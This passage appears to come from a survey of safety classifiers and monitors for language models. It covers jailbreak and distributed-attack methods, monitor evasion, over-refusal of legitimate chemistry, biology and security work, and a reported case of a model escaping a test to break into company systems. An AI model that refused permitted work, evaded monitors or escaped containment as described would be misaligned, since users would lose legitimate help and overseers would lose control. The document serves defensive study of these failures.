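All of these filters judge one answer or one conversation, but a user can combine individually harmless answers into something harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines direct harm as harm that a single message causes by itself, so a monitor needs no context to find it. Single-prompt guard models were developed in that setting.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) gives perhaps the simplest example of the other case. Its only rule is that facts p₁ and p₂ together imply q, which is forbidden. A collection containing only p₁ or only p₂ is safe, but the two combined are not.

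Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents and proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. Even careful checks of each part therefore cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. In public records of 900 tasks that involved several tools, 42.6% of the tasks had a step that needed more than one earlier result at once. This shows that ordinary work often has this structure, but it does not measure how often people combine answers to do harm.

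Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much each answer contributes. A jailbreaker wants the model to produce a forbidden text, whereas the attacker they consider wants to learn something forbidden from permitted answers. Suppose this attacker gives the correct conclusion a probability p before reading an answer and p′ afterwards. The leakage is

p′ · ln(p′ / p).

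Going from 0.1 to 0.2 leaks 0.14, and going from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks 1.98.

An operator could try to limit the expected leakage of each answer to ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total expected leakage over k answers in separate conversations is then at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, 20 answers with a limit of 0.1 each could leak up to 2.0, enough to take the attacker from 0.1 to 0.9. To keep the total low, the operator has to set a much stricter limit for each answer.

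The paper shows how an operator could enforce such a limit by withholding answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the system answers only 10% of the time, so harmless users lose 90% of the benefit. The paper also proves an upper bound on the usefulness of any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε.

No operator would accept a service that gives no answer nine times out of ten. Calculating the worst possible leakage would also require a list of forbidden questions and assumptions about what attackers already believe. The analysis is more useful for explaining why strict limits on each answer make a service so much less helpful, which gives operators a reason to look for patterns across answers instead.

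More context helps a guard model only if the model has learned to use it. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guards on harmful tasks divided into steps, which were instructions to an agent rather than answers from a model. Given only the first step, each guard flagged at most 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps joined together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The three sizes scored similarly, which suggests that their training data limits them more than their size does.

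An exchange classifier can follow a project through one conversation, but not across conversations or accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this case in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

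Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on AI agents that attempted cyber attacks in simulated traffic. A standard monitor caught attacks divided among accounts only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. The new monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on several accounts. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, presumably because more unrelated requests ended up in the same groups. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one in the main simulations, and the ratio on a large public service is probably much higher.

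## How many harmless answers are blocked?

Every output check, like the monitor Brown and colleagues built, has to find a few harmful answers among many harmless ones. Suppose a service gives a million answers, 100 of them harmful, and a check flags 95 of those. The table shows how many of the 999,900 harmless answers it would also flag at three false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Harmful answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Flags that are right | Harmless answers blocked per harmful one |
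|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% | 5 |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 20% | 95 | about 200,000 | 0.05% | 2,105 |

The rows stand for three checks of different quality. A single check could move to a higher row only by catching fewer harmful answers. In general,

share of flags that are right = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f),

where π is the share of answers that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. In this example, most flags are wrong unless f is below about 0.01%.

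An operator may still want to block answers, depending on the harm. Blocking five harmless answers to stop one set of weapon instructions is probably worthwhile, but blocking 2,105 to stop one insult is not. JailGuard wrongly flags 13.8% of harmless text prompts, which puts it near the bottom row. Claude's self-assessment is in the middle row at 1%, but it only marks cases for review.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

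An operator can fix the false positive rate without any examples of attacks.

1. Collect ordinary conversations that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score each one. For a streaming check, keep the highest score in the answer, because a single crossing of the threshold stops it.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that only the target share lies above it. With 100,000 conversations and a target of 0.1%, that means 100 conversations.
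4. Keep the threshold there and measure the detection rate on a separate set of attacks.

The sample has to be large because the estimate depends on the few conversations above the threshold. At a target of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 would have only ten, and the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the target. The method also treats all ordinary traffic as harmless. This makes little difference at 0.1%, but at a target of 0.01%, the few harmful conversations in the sample could account for most of those above the threshold.

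Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of two thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers, and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could flag at most 5% of single-message conversations in WildChat. Refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on WildChat's longer conversations, and by at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a collection for measuring needless refusals.

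Rates from a balanced test collection don't carry over to real use, for two reasons. One is that harmful answers make up a much smaller share of real traffic. If half the answers are harmful, a check with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate is correct for 99% of the answers it flags, compared with 0.9% in the traffic above.

The other reason is that the false positive rate is an average over the harmless cases the tester chose. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Neither figure predicts how often the classifiers would interrupt ordinary users, most of whom never ask about chemistry.

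### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Sharma and colleagues measured this by running their classifiers on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true rise could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Those classifiers looked only for chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to wider rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An earlier prototype with those rules had refused about 44%.

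Cunningham and colleagues tested the next generation, which also has the wider rules, in a shadow deployment that logged flags on live traffic but blocked nothing. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38%, but one is a share of queries and the other a share of conversations. A conversation can contain many queries, so part of the difference may come from counting different units. But the newer system also covers more subjects, which should have raised its rate.

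Most of the fall in the refusal rate happened before the design changed. Cunningham and colleagues compared their exchange classifier with a rebuilt version of the first-generation system, which already refused only 0.073% of real traffic. This is most likely because they set the rebuilt classifiers' threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit than Sharma and colleagues had used. The exchange classifier roughly halved the 0.073% rate. Of the later designs, a cascade of two classifiers refused 0.036% and the final version refused 0.050%.

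The final version is also a cascade, but its first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activations as Claude writes. The probe cannot refuse anything by itself. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system flagged roughly one in 110 of those exchanges.

Two features of the training keep the probe from reacting to a single odd word. It produces a raw score z for each token, positive if the text looks harmful, and the training averages the latest 16:

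z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)) / 16.

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The score of 8 alone would correspond to more than 99.9%. In live use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces this simple average.

The training also weights the penalty at each token by

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s)), summed over all the tokens s that it scores.

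A confident false alarm in a harmless answer therefore accounts for most of the penalty, much as a single flag in live use would stop the user from seeing the rest of the answer. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless add almost nothing to the penalty. The probe can thus score the innocent opening of a harmful answer as harmless, whereas the first generation's training labelled it harmful.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Their errors are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so when one scores a harmless exchange as harmful, the other often scores it as harmless. The probe alone flagged harmless science requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so combining the scores is especially important for scientists.

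### Six filters on prompts and answers

Anthropic's classifiers cover a few subjects, but most commercial filters cover many. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (December 2025, published at ACL 2026), Xin, Chen and colleagues tested six filters. They ran five of them on both the prompt and the answer, as a real service might.

Xin and colleagues merged five collections of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates, and paired each of the remaining 417 with a harmless request on the same topic. They then ran ten kinds of attack against five small open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. An attempt passed a filter if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

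The middle columns show the percentage of requests without a jailbreak that each filter flagged. The last two show the percentage of jailbreak attempts on Vicuna that passed. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and sets it inside another task. Without a filter, TAP succeeded 88% of the time and ReNeLLM 85%.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | TAP attempts passed | ReNeLLM attempts passed |
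|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77 | 5 | 34 | 35 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 58 | 8 |
| GradSafe (prompts only) | 97 | 12 | 14 | 99 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, but this means little when the filters include PromptGuard, which also flagged every harmless request. A badly chosen threshold is probably the cause, since PromptGuard did much better when Piet and colleagues set it to flag 1% of harmless cases. The results for o3 and Llama Guard are better evidence that filters stop many published attacks. On nearly every model, o3 let through fewer than 10% of attempts of any kind, but it flagged more than twice as many harmless requests as Llama Guard.

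The separate results for answers are harder to interpret because they include attempts that the target model refused, as did the tests by Wang and colleagues. Llama Guard flagged 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to an attack that succeeded 97% of the time, and none of its answers to one that succeeded 6% of the time. A few of the printed figures cannot be right. For example, against PAIR on GPT-4o, PromptGuard is reported to have flagged 99% of prompts but let 29% of attempts pass.

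Wrongly flagged requests most often concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. They included requests for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, a poem about the Holocaust and an account of how the Columbine school shooting was planned. Xin and colleagues attribute these errors to sensitivity to alarming words. Some of their labels are open to dispute. For example, they count a request for a social media thread on the most common methods of suicide as harmless, but many operators would want to block it.

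The false positive rates are for prompts, and the study does not report how often the filters flagged the answers to these harmless requests. The rates would also be far lower in ordinary traffic. If one request in 100 were on such a topic and Llama Guard wrongly flagged no other requests, its overall false positive rate would be 0.06%.

### Who gets blocked

Despite that low average, a historian of the Holocaust would still have about 6% of requests blocked. Sharma and colleagues found the same concentration in chemistry. In 1,000 real chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused across Claude.ai. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

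Safeguards were still blocking harmless answers in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards active. For most blocked requests, a weaker Claude Opus model answers instead. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, had scored 74.2% on the same test, so wrong answers from the weaker model can hardly explain the fall. Blocked questions were probably counted as failures.

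On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and that the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards handed over to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards handed over about 15% of the tasks.

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic chose to accept these errors when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology questions because it could not yet reliably separate the dangerous ones. Those affected included students, clinicians, and patients trying to understand lab results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model,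 so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

Whether a toxicologist's blocked request counts as a false positive depends on the definition. By Anthropic's standard the flag was correct because the classifier applied its rules correctly, even though the toxicologist had done nothing harmful. Published false positive rates can therefore understate how many harmless people a system turns away.

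Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it blocks although they are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. With a larger margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is more likely to obtain something harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. In a July post, Anthropic listed log analysis, incident response and the study of captured malware among the harmless work that the margin might block.

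*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, with vague answers counted as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for securing systems, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs, all of which are everyday tasks for people who defend computer systems.

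Telling the model that the work was authorised increased refusals. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Prompts that mention authorisation might concern riskier tasks, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the same prompts, and refusals fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

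These refusals came from the models' own training, but a separate harm detector would face the same difficulty, because anyone can claim to be authorised and a detector that reads only the conversation can't check the claim. Anthropic addresses this by verifying people outside the conversation and giving approved life scientists less restrictive safeguards.

Bianco (2026), who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that attackers can avoid this problem by using open models that refuse very little. Bianco describes a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused, and switching to an open one delayed the response. A security vendor has an interest in this argument, but the case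 shows that an average refusal rate is a poor guide to the damage, because a refusal during a break-in does far more harm than one during a homework session.

### What happens after a wrong flag

The damage also depends on what the system does with a flagged answer. If releasing a harmful answer costs H, and acting on a harmless one costs C, then acting is worthwhile when

p / (1 − p) > C / H,

where p is the probability that the answer is harmful. An operator can therefore use a lower threshold for an action that does little damage when it is wrong.

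A visible block delays the user, but the user knows what happened and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. An automated agent may be unable to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent defending a network could fail at a step without anyone noticing and report the task complete. Passing the request to a weaker model usually does less damage than blocking it, which makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered such a switch. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% figure for queries, because a session can include many requests.

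If MLLM-Protector's detector mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the system may rewrite it needlessly. This can be worse than blocking the answer because the user may not notice the change. For example, someone asking about a medicine would look elsewhere if the answer were blocked, but might not if they got a fluent rewrite with the dose missing.

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards made the model less capable on requests about developing frontier language models, and users were not told. A researcher who got a poor result could not tell whether the idea or the safeguard was at fault. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and have very few false positives. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff"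 and made the switch to a weaker model visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A silent flag that only marks a conversation for review leaves the answer intact, so C is small at first. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a million answers would still lead to about 10,000 needless reviews, each of which would reduce a user's privacy. If the operator suspended accounts based on the flag alone, about 99 in 100 suspensions would be mistakes at the rates in the opening example, and each would harm the user far more than one blocked answer.

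## What the checks cost in computing and delay

An output check uses computing power on every answer, including the great majority that it releases, and it can make users wait. More computing does not always mean a longer wait. An operator with enough processors can run eight altered prompts at once and get all eight answers in about the time of one, but this still uses the computing power needed for all eight.

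Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters performs 2N arithmetic operations per token. This standard approximation leaves out a part of the computation per token that grows with the length of the text. The estimate is the same for reading and writing, but reading is much faster because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, whereas it has to write new text one token at a time.

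### The bill for a 500-token answer

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 100 tokens and the target model answers in 500, so it processes 600 in total. The table shows each check's extra computation as a share of that total, where p is the length of the prompt and a is the length of the answer.

| Check | Extra computation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, N copies | N − 1 | 900% for ten copies |
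| JailGuard, N variants | N | 800% for eight variants |
| PARDEN, whole answer repeated | 2a / (p + a) | 167% |
| PARDEN, first 60 tokens repeated | (a + 60) / (p + a) | 93% |
| Plain question about harm, new context | a / (p + a) | 83% |
| Guard model, r times the target's size | r | 25% if r is a quarter |
| Self-assessment, i tokens of instruction and o of output | (i + o) / (p + a) | 5% if i is 20 and o is 10 |
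| Linear probe on L layers, each with d numbers | L · d / N | 0.0007% for a large open model |

SmoothLLM shows the user one of the answers it generated for its altered copies, so the two-copy version that sharply cut GCG's success needs only one additional query. JailGuard has to answer the original prompt as well as the variants, so each variant adds a query. The PARDEN rows leave out the examples in its prompt. These never change, so an operator can process them once and keep the result.

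Rewriting a harmful answer takes a lot of computation but happens rarely. A rewriter as large as the target model, which reads the prompt and the harmful answer and writes 500 new tokens, adds 183% to the computation for that answer. If it ran on 2% of answers, the average increase across all answers would be below 4%.

The comparison changes with longer prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, point out that input makes up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. With a 5,000-token prompt and the same answer, PARDEN's full repetition would add only 18% to the computation and self-assessment about 0.5%, because neither processes the prompt again. JailGuard would still add 800%, and a guard model a quarter of the target's size would add 25% if it read the whole exchange. So PARDEN could need less computation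 than such a guard where users paste in long documents.

### Which answers can stream

At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, but the user can normally start reading almost at once. Consistency checks such as SmoothLLM and JailGuard collect the answers to all the variants before they vote or compare, so the user sees nothing for about ten seconds. PARDEN waits for the answer and then has the model repeat it, which takes about 20 seconds in total, or a little over 11 if the repetition stops after 60 tokens. A guard that judges complete answers can read 500 tokens quickly, but the user still has to wait for the model to finish writing them.

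Streaming checks avoid most of this wait, and storing their earlier results keeps the added computation low. If an exchange classifier checked the example every 50 tokens without stored results, it would read 150 tokens, then 200, and so on up to 600, for a total of 3,750. With stored results, it reads each of the 600 tokens once. Cunningham and colleagues note in their study of more efficient classifiers that a separate classifier still runs at least one step behind the target model, whereas a probe can compute its score while the target model produces the token.

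Self-assessment does not delay the answer, because it starts when the answer is complete. But the user already has the answer by the time anyone acts on a flag. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups the flags by organisation every night and refers accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

### Reusing the conversation in memory

For each token, every layer of a language model computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. It stores them in a KV (key-value) cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. When Claude finishes an answer, the cache covers the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic add their instruction at the end, so Claude can reuse the cache and process only the instruction and its own short assessment.

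A separate guard model cannot use Claude's cache because its weights are different. It has to process the conversation from the beginning, often along with a long list of rules that Claude already learned in training.

According to 凤凰网, the assessment takes about ten output tokens, and Anthropic measured less than 2% added computation on live traffic. This is below the 5% in the table, as expected if real conversations are longer than 600 tokens. Ten tokens are hardly enough for the one-sentence explanation that Zhang and colleagues list as part of the assessment, so Claude presumably writes it only for some conversations.

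Moving the answer to a new context loses this saving, because the cached values for an answer depend on everything before it, including the attacker's prompt. An operator who wants the judge to assess the answer without the attacker's prompt therefore has to have the answer processed a second time.

### Screening everything cheaply first

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and a costlier one on whatever looks suspicious. Its cost per exchange is

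C = c₁ + f · c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the screening check, c₂ the cost of the main check and f the share of traffic that the screen passes on. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the screening classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1,

C = 0.33 + 0.10 · 1 = 0.43,

so the cascade needs 43% of the computation that the main classifier would need to check everything. The screen accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which is the share that the paper reports.

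The paper's overall savings do not quite match this sum. The main classifier alone used a third as much computation as the older exchange classifier, thanks to a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, and the whole cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. By those figures, the cascade uses 56% as much computation as the main classifier, rather than the 43% given by the formula. The real system may do some computation that the formula omits.

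The screen uses most of the compute, so passing on less traffic saves little. Halving f lowers the total from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the screen's compute lowers it to 0.27. But a screen that uses less compute is usually weaker, and any attack it misses never reaches the main classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of attacks from their earlier red-team tests.

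### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces activations, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b,

where ψ(t) holds the activations from all layers at token t, w holds the weights and b is a constant. A positive z means that the probe puts the probability of harm above one half. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe can be this small because the target model has already done the work of interpreting the text.

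In live use, Anthropic's probe smooths its scores with a running average, because that requires storing one number rather than the last 16 scores. The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues used a similar average on probabilities:

m(t) = 0.5 · s(t) + 0.5 · m(t − 1),

where s(t) is the probability of harm at token t and m starts at 0. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the average peaks at 0.48, but a second 0.9 in place of the last 0.1 would raise it to 0.69.

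Averaging over the whole prompt worked much worse, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. A probe trained and tested that way did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study. The probe with the running average used about 0.1% as much computing as the target model, and its performance fell between those of two classifiers that used 2% and 9%. A retrained copy of the target model's last layer did better still, using roughly 4% and about matching a classifier that used 25%. The researchers could not publish exact computing figures because of commercial secrecy, so those for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative.

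Anthropic's later probe uses a weighted loss because exchanges that turn harmful can begin with harmless text. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Each exchange has a single label, so an ordinary loss pushes the score for the opening towards 100% in one and 0% in the other, and the loss is lowest at 50%. The weighted loss removes most of this effect. If the probe puts the probability of harm at 5% in the opening and 95% in the harmful passage, a token in that passage counts 361 times as much as one in the opening.

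Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's screening classifier and nearly as well as the main one. Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers removed the smoothing or the weighting, and most often when they removed both. They also succeeded more often when the probe read fewer layers. The red-teamers had not aimed their attacks at a probe, so this result is better evidence of the probe's accuracy than of its resistance to attacks aimed at it.

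### Why the probe and the classifier do better together

Averaging two detectors' scores helps most when they make different mistakes. If both scores have errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ, then the error of the average is smaller by a factor of

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging leaves 97% of the error. With a correlation of 0.3, it leaves 81%.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe and main classifier work well together because their scores are less correlated than those of the cascade's two external classifiers. All three learned from the same kind of data, but only the probe reads the target model's activations. Combining the probe with the main classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers together, a pair that takes more computing to run. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data,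 which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the main classifier.

In this test, a cascade with the probe as its screen stopped more attacks than the main classifier alone, using a hundredth of the computation. The reduction was smaller on live traffic, where the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the main classifier. Since the probe itself uses almost no computation, the formula gives a total of about 0.055 times the computation needed to run the main classifier on everything, an 18-fold reduction.

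### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 system added 23.7% to the computation of the model it guarded. The January 2026 paper instead compares the newer designs with a rebuilt version of the 2025 system, whose computation is set to 100. The last column restates the figures with the exchange classifier as the baseline.

| System | Rebuilt older system = 100 | Exchange classifier = 100 |
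|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 100 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 18.5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The 40-fold reduction in computation given in the paper's abstract compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The reduction from the older system is about 29-fold, which is the more useful figure for an operator deciding whether to replace that system.

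Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the guarded model's own computation "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The two sets of figures agree fairly well, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. But the overhead also depends on the size of the guarded model. The 23.7% comes from guarding a Sonnet model, and Opus models need more computation, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to them. The overhead was probably above 1% for Sonnet 4.5, on which Anthropic tested the final system.

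### Seconds and dollars

Xin and colleagues timed six filters on 417 attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The times include checking both the prompt and the answer, except for GradSafe, which checks only prompts.

| Filter | Seconds per case |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.028 |
| InjecGuard | 0.030 |
| PromptGuard | 0.219 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.455 |
| o3 | 7.22 |
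| GradSafe | 40.67 |

(The paper's text gives some of the same numbers in milliseconds, but a reasoning model such as o3 could not finish in seven milliseconds.)

The times partly reflect the hardware and software. PromptGuard took nearly eight times as long as Llama Guard, even though it has 86 million parameters and Llama Guard has billions. Xin and colleagues conclude that most filters add little overhead, which is fair for the first four rows. GradSafe takes 40 seconds because it computes gradients for every prompt, which makes it too slow for live chat.

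They give a price only for o3, which costs $0.0096 per case, or $9,600 per million. They recommend o3 for high-stakes uses and audits. A cascade would make it more practical. If Llama Guard screened all traffic and passed 5% to o3, o3 would cost $480 per million cases and the average delay would be about 0.4 seconds. Users whose cases went to o3 would still wait more than seven seconds.

### Thirteen guardrails on five measures

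The guardrail survey *SoK* compares 13 set-ups on safety (how many attacks succeeded and how many passed the guardrail), efficiency (extra delay and graphics memory) and usefulness (false positives). It rescales each measure so that the best of the 13 scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The table shows seven of the set-ups.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Attack success | Attacks passed | Delay | Memory | False positives | Average |
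|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, prompts | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard, answers | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard, answers | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SmoothLLM, answers to variants | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GuardReasoner, answers | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
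| GuardReasoner, prompts | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

No guardrail did best on every measure. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, gave the strongest protection but was slow and used the most memory. PromptGuard had the highest average score even though about 60% of attacks got past it, because memory use counts as much as attack success in the average. An operator worried about weapons would give attack success more weight than memory use.

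None of the five measures counts total computation, so SmoothLLM appears to need less than it does. It needs almost no extra memory because it loads no second model, and its delay is modest, presumably because the altered copies of the prompt run in parallel. But the target model still has to answer every copy. SmoothLLM also gave the worst protection of the 13 guardrails, with an average attack success of 30.3%, compared with 23.7% with no guardrail. The increase came from a single collection of attacks that spread a request over a conversation, where success rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

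When the same guard model could check either prompts or answers, checking answers took longer because the target model had to finish writing first. Some input filters shortened the average response time on attacks by stopping the target model before it wrote anything. However, checking answers produced fewer false positives.

### Reading internal states before the model answers

Azov and colleagues go further with SALLIE, a detector that doesn't need the model to generate any answer. This makes it an alternative to an output check.

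1. The model reads the prompt once, and SALLIE takes the activations at the last token from a range of layers.
2. At each layer, SALLIE finds the k most similar sets of activations among about 65,000 stored examples and computes the share that came from attacks.
3. It averages these shares over the layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

If k is 5 and the nearest examples at three layers include five, four and three attacks, the score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8.

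This check took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds per 1,000 tokens of text on three small models. JailGuard, with eight generations per input, took a median of 12.9 seconds. Azov and colleagues caution that the timings come from different serving set-ups, but a large gap is to be expected given the two designs. The search through stored examples can also be slow. For images on one model, it took about a second. The researchers cut this to under 0.05 seconds by compressing the activations, with almost the same accuracy.

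SALLIE was faster than JailGuard but not always more sensitive. With the model Phi-3.5, SALLIE missed 39% of text jailbreaks and flagged 0.5% of harmless text, while JailGuard missed 12% and flagged 8%. Their thresholds were chosen in different ways, so these figures do not show which would miss fewer jailbreaks at the same false positive rate.

A company that uses a commercial model through an online interface cannot read the model's activations, so it can run a consistency check or its own guard, but not a probe or SALLIE. Azov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, placing an open model in front of the closed one and reading the open model's activations instead. The settings may also need adjusting for each model. SALLIE missed all 140 injections from one collection with Gemma 3 but caught all of them with Phi-3.5.

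## Do the checks hold against people who keep trying?

Anthropic's linear probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a stored collection, but the people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat other classifiers. Any fixed list of old attacks has this weakness. The developer of a new check can train it on similar attacks and adjust the threshold until few get through, but an attacker facing the finished check can change a failed prompt and try again.

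An adaptive test imitates an attacker who keeps trying. The testers know how the defence works, or at least see how it responds, and design their attacks to get past it. Even a few retries can make a defence much less effective. The two-layer defence by Bayoumi and colleagues cut attack success on Qwen by 71% on fixed prompts, but by only 39% when another language model had up to ten attempts at each request.

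Published adaptive tests have defeated many defences that had looked strong, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that no defence is perfectly robust. An adaptive test can also be too weak, as when SmoothLLM's developers attacked a stand-in for the defence rather than the defence itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks may overfit to a limited set of cases, so they also recommend regular testing by people.

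### A private contest and a public one

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of Constitutional Classifiers by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system with its developer's permission. They did this through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

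The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in one field. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need specific, correct help with many steps and could not check the answers. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers when graded against a list of expected details. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak got the model to answer, and the programme paid out a total of $95,000.

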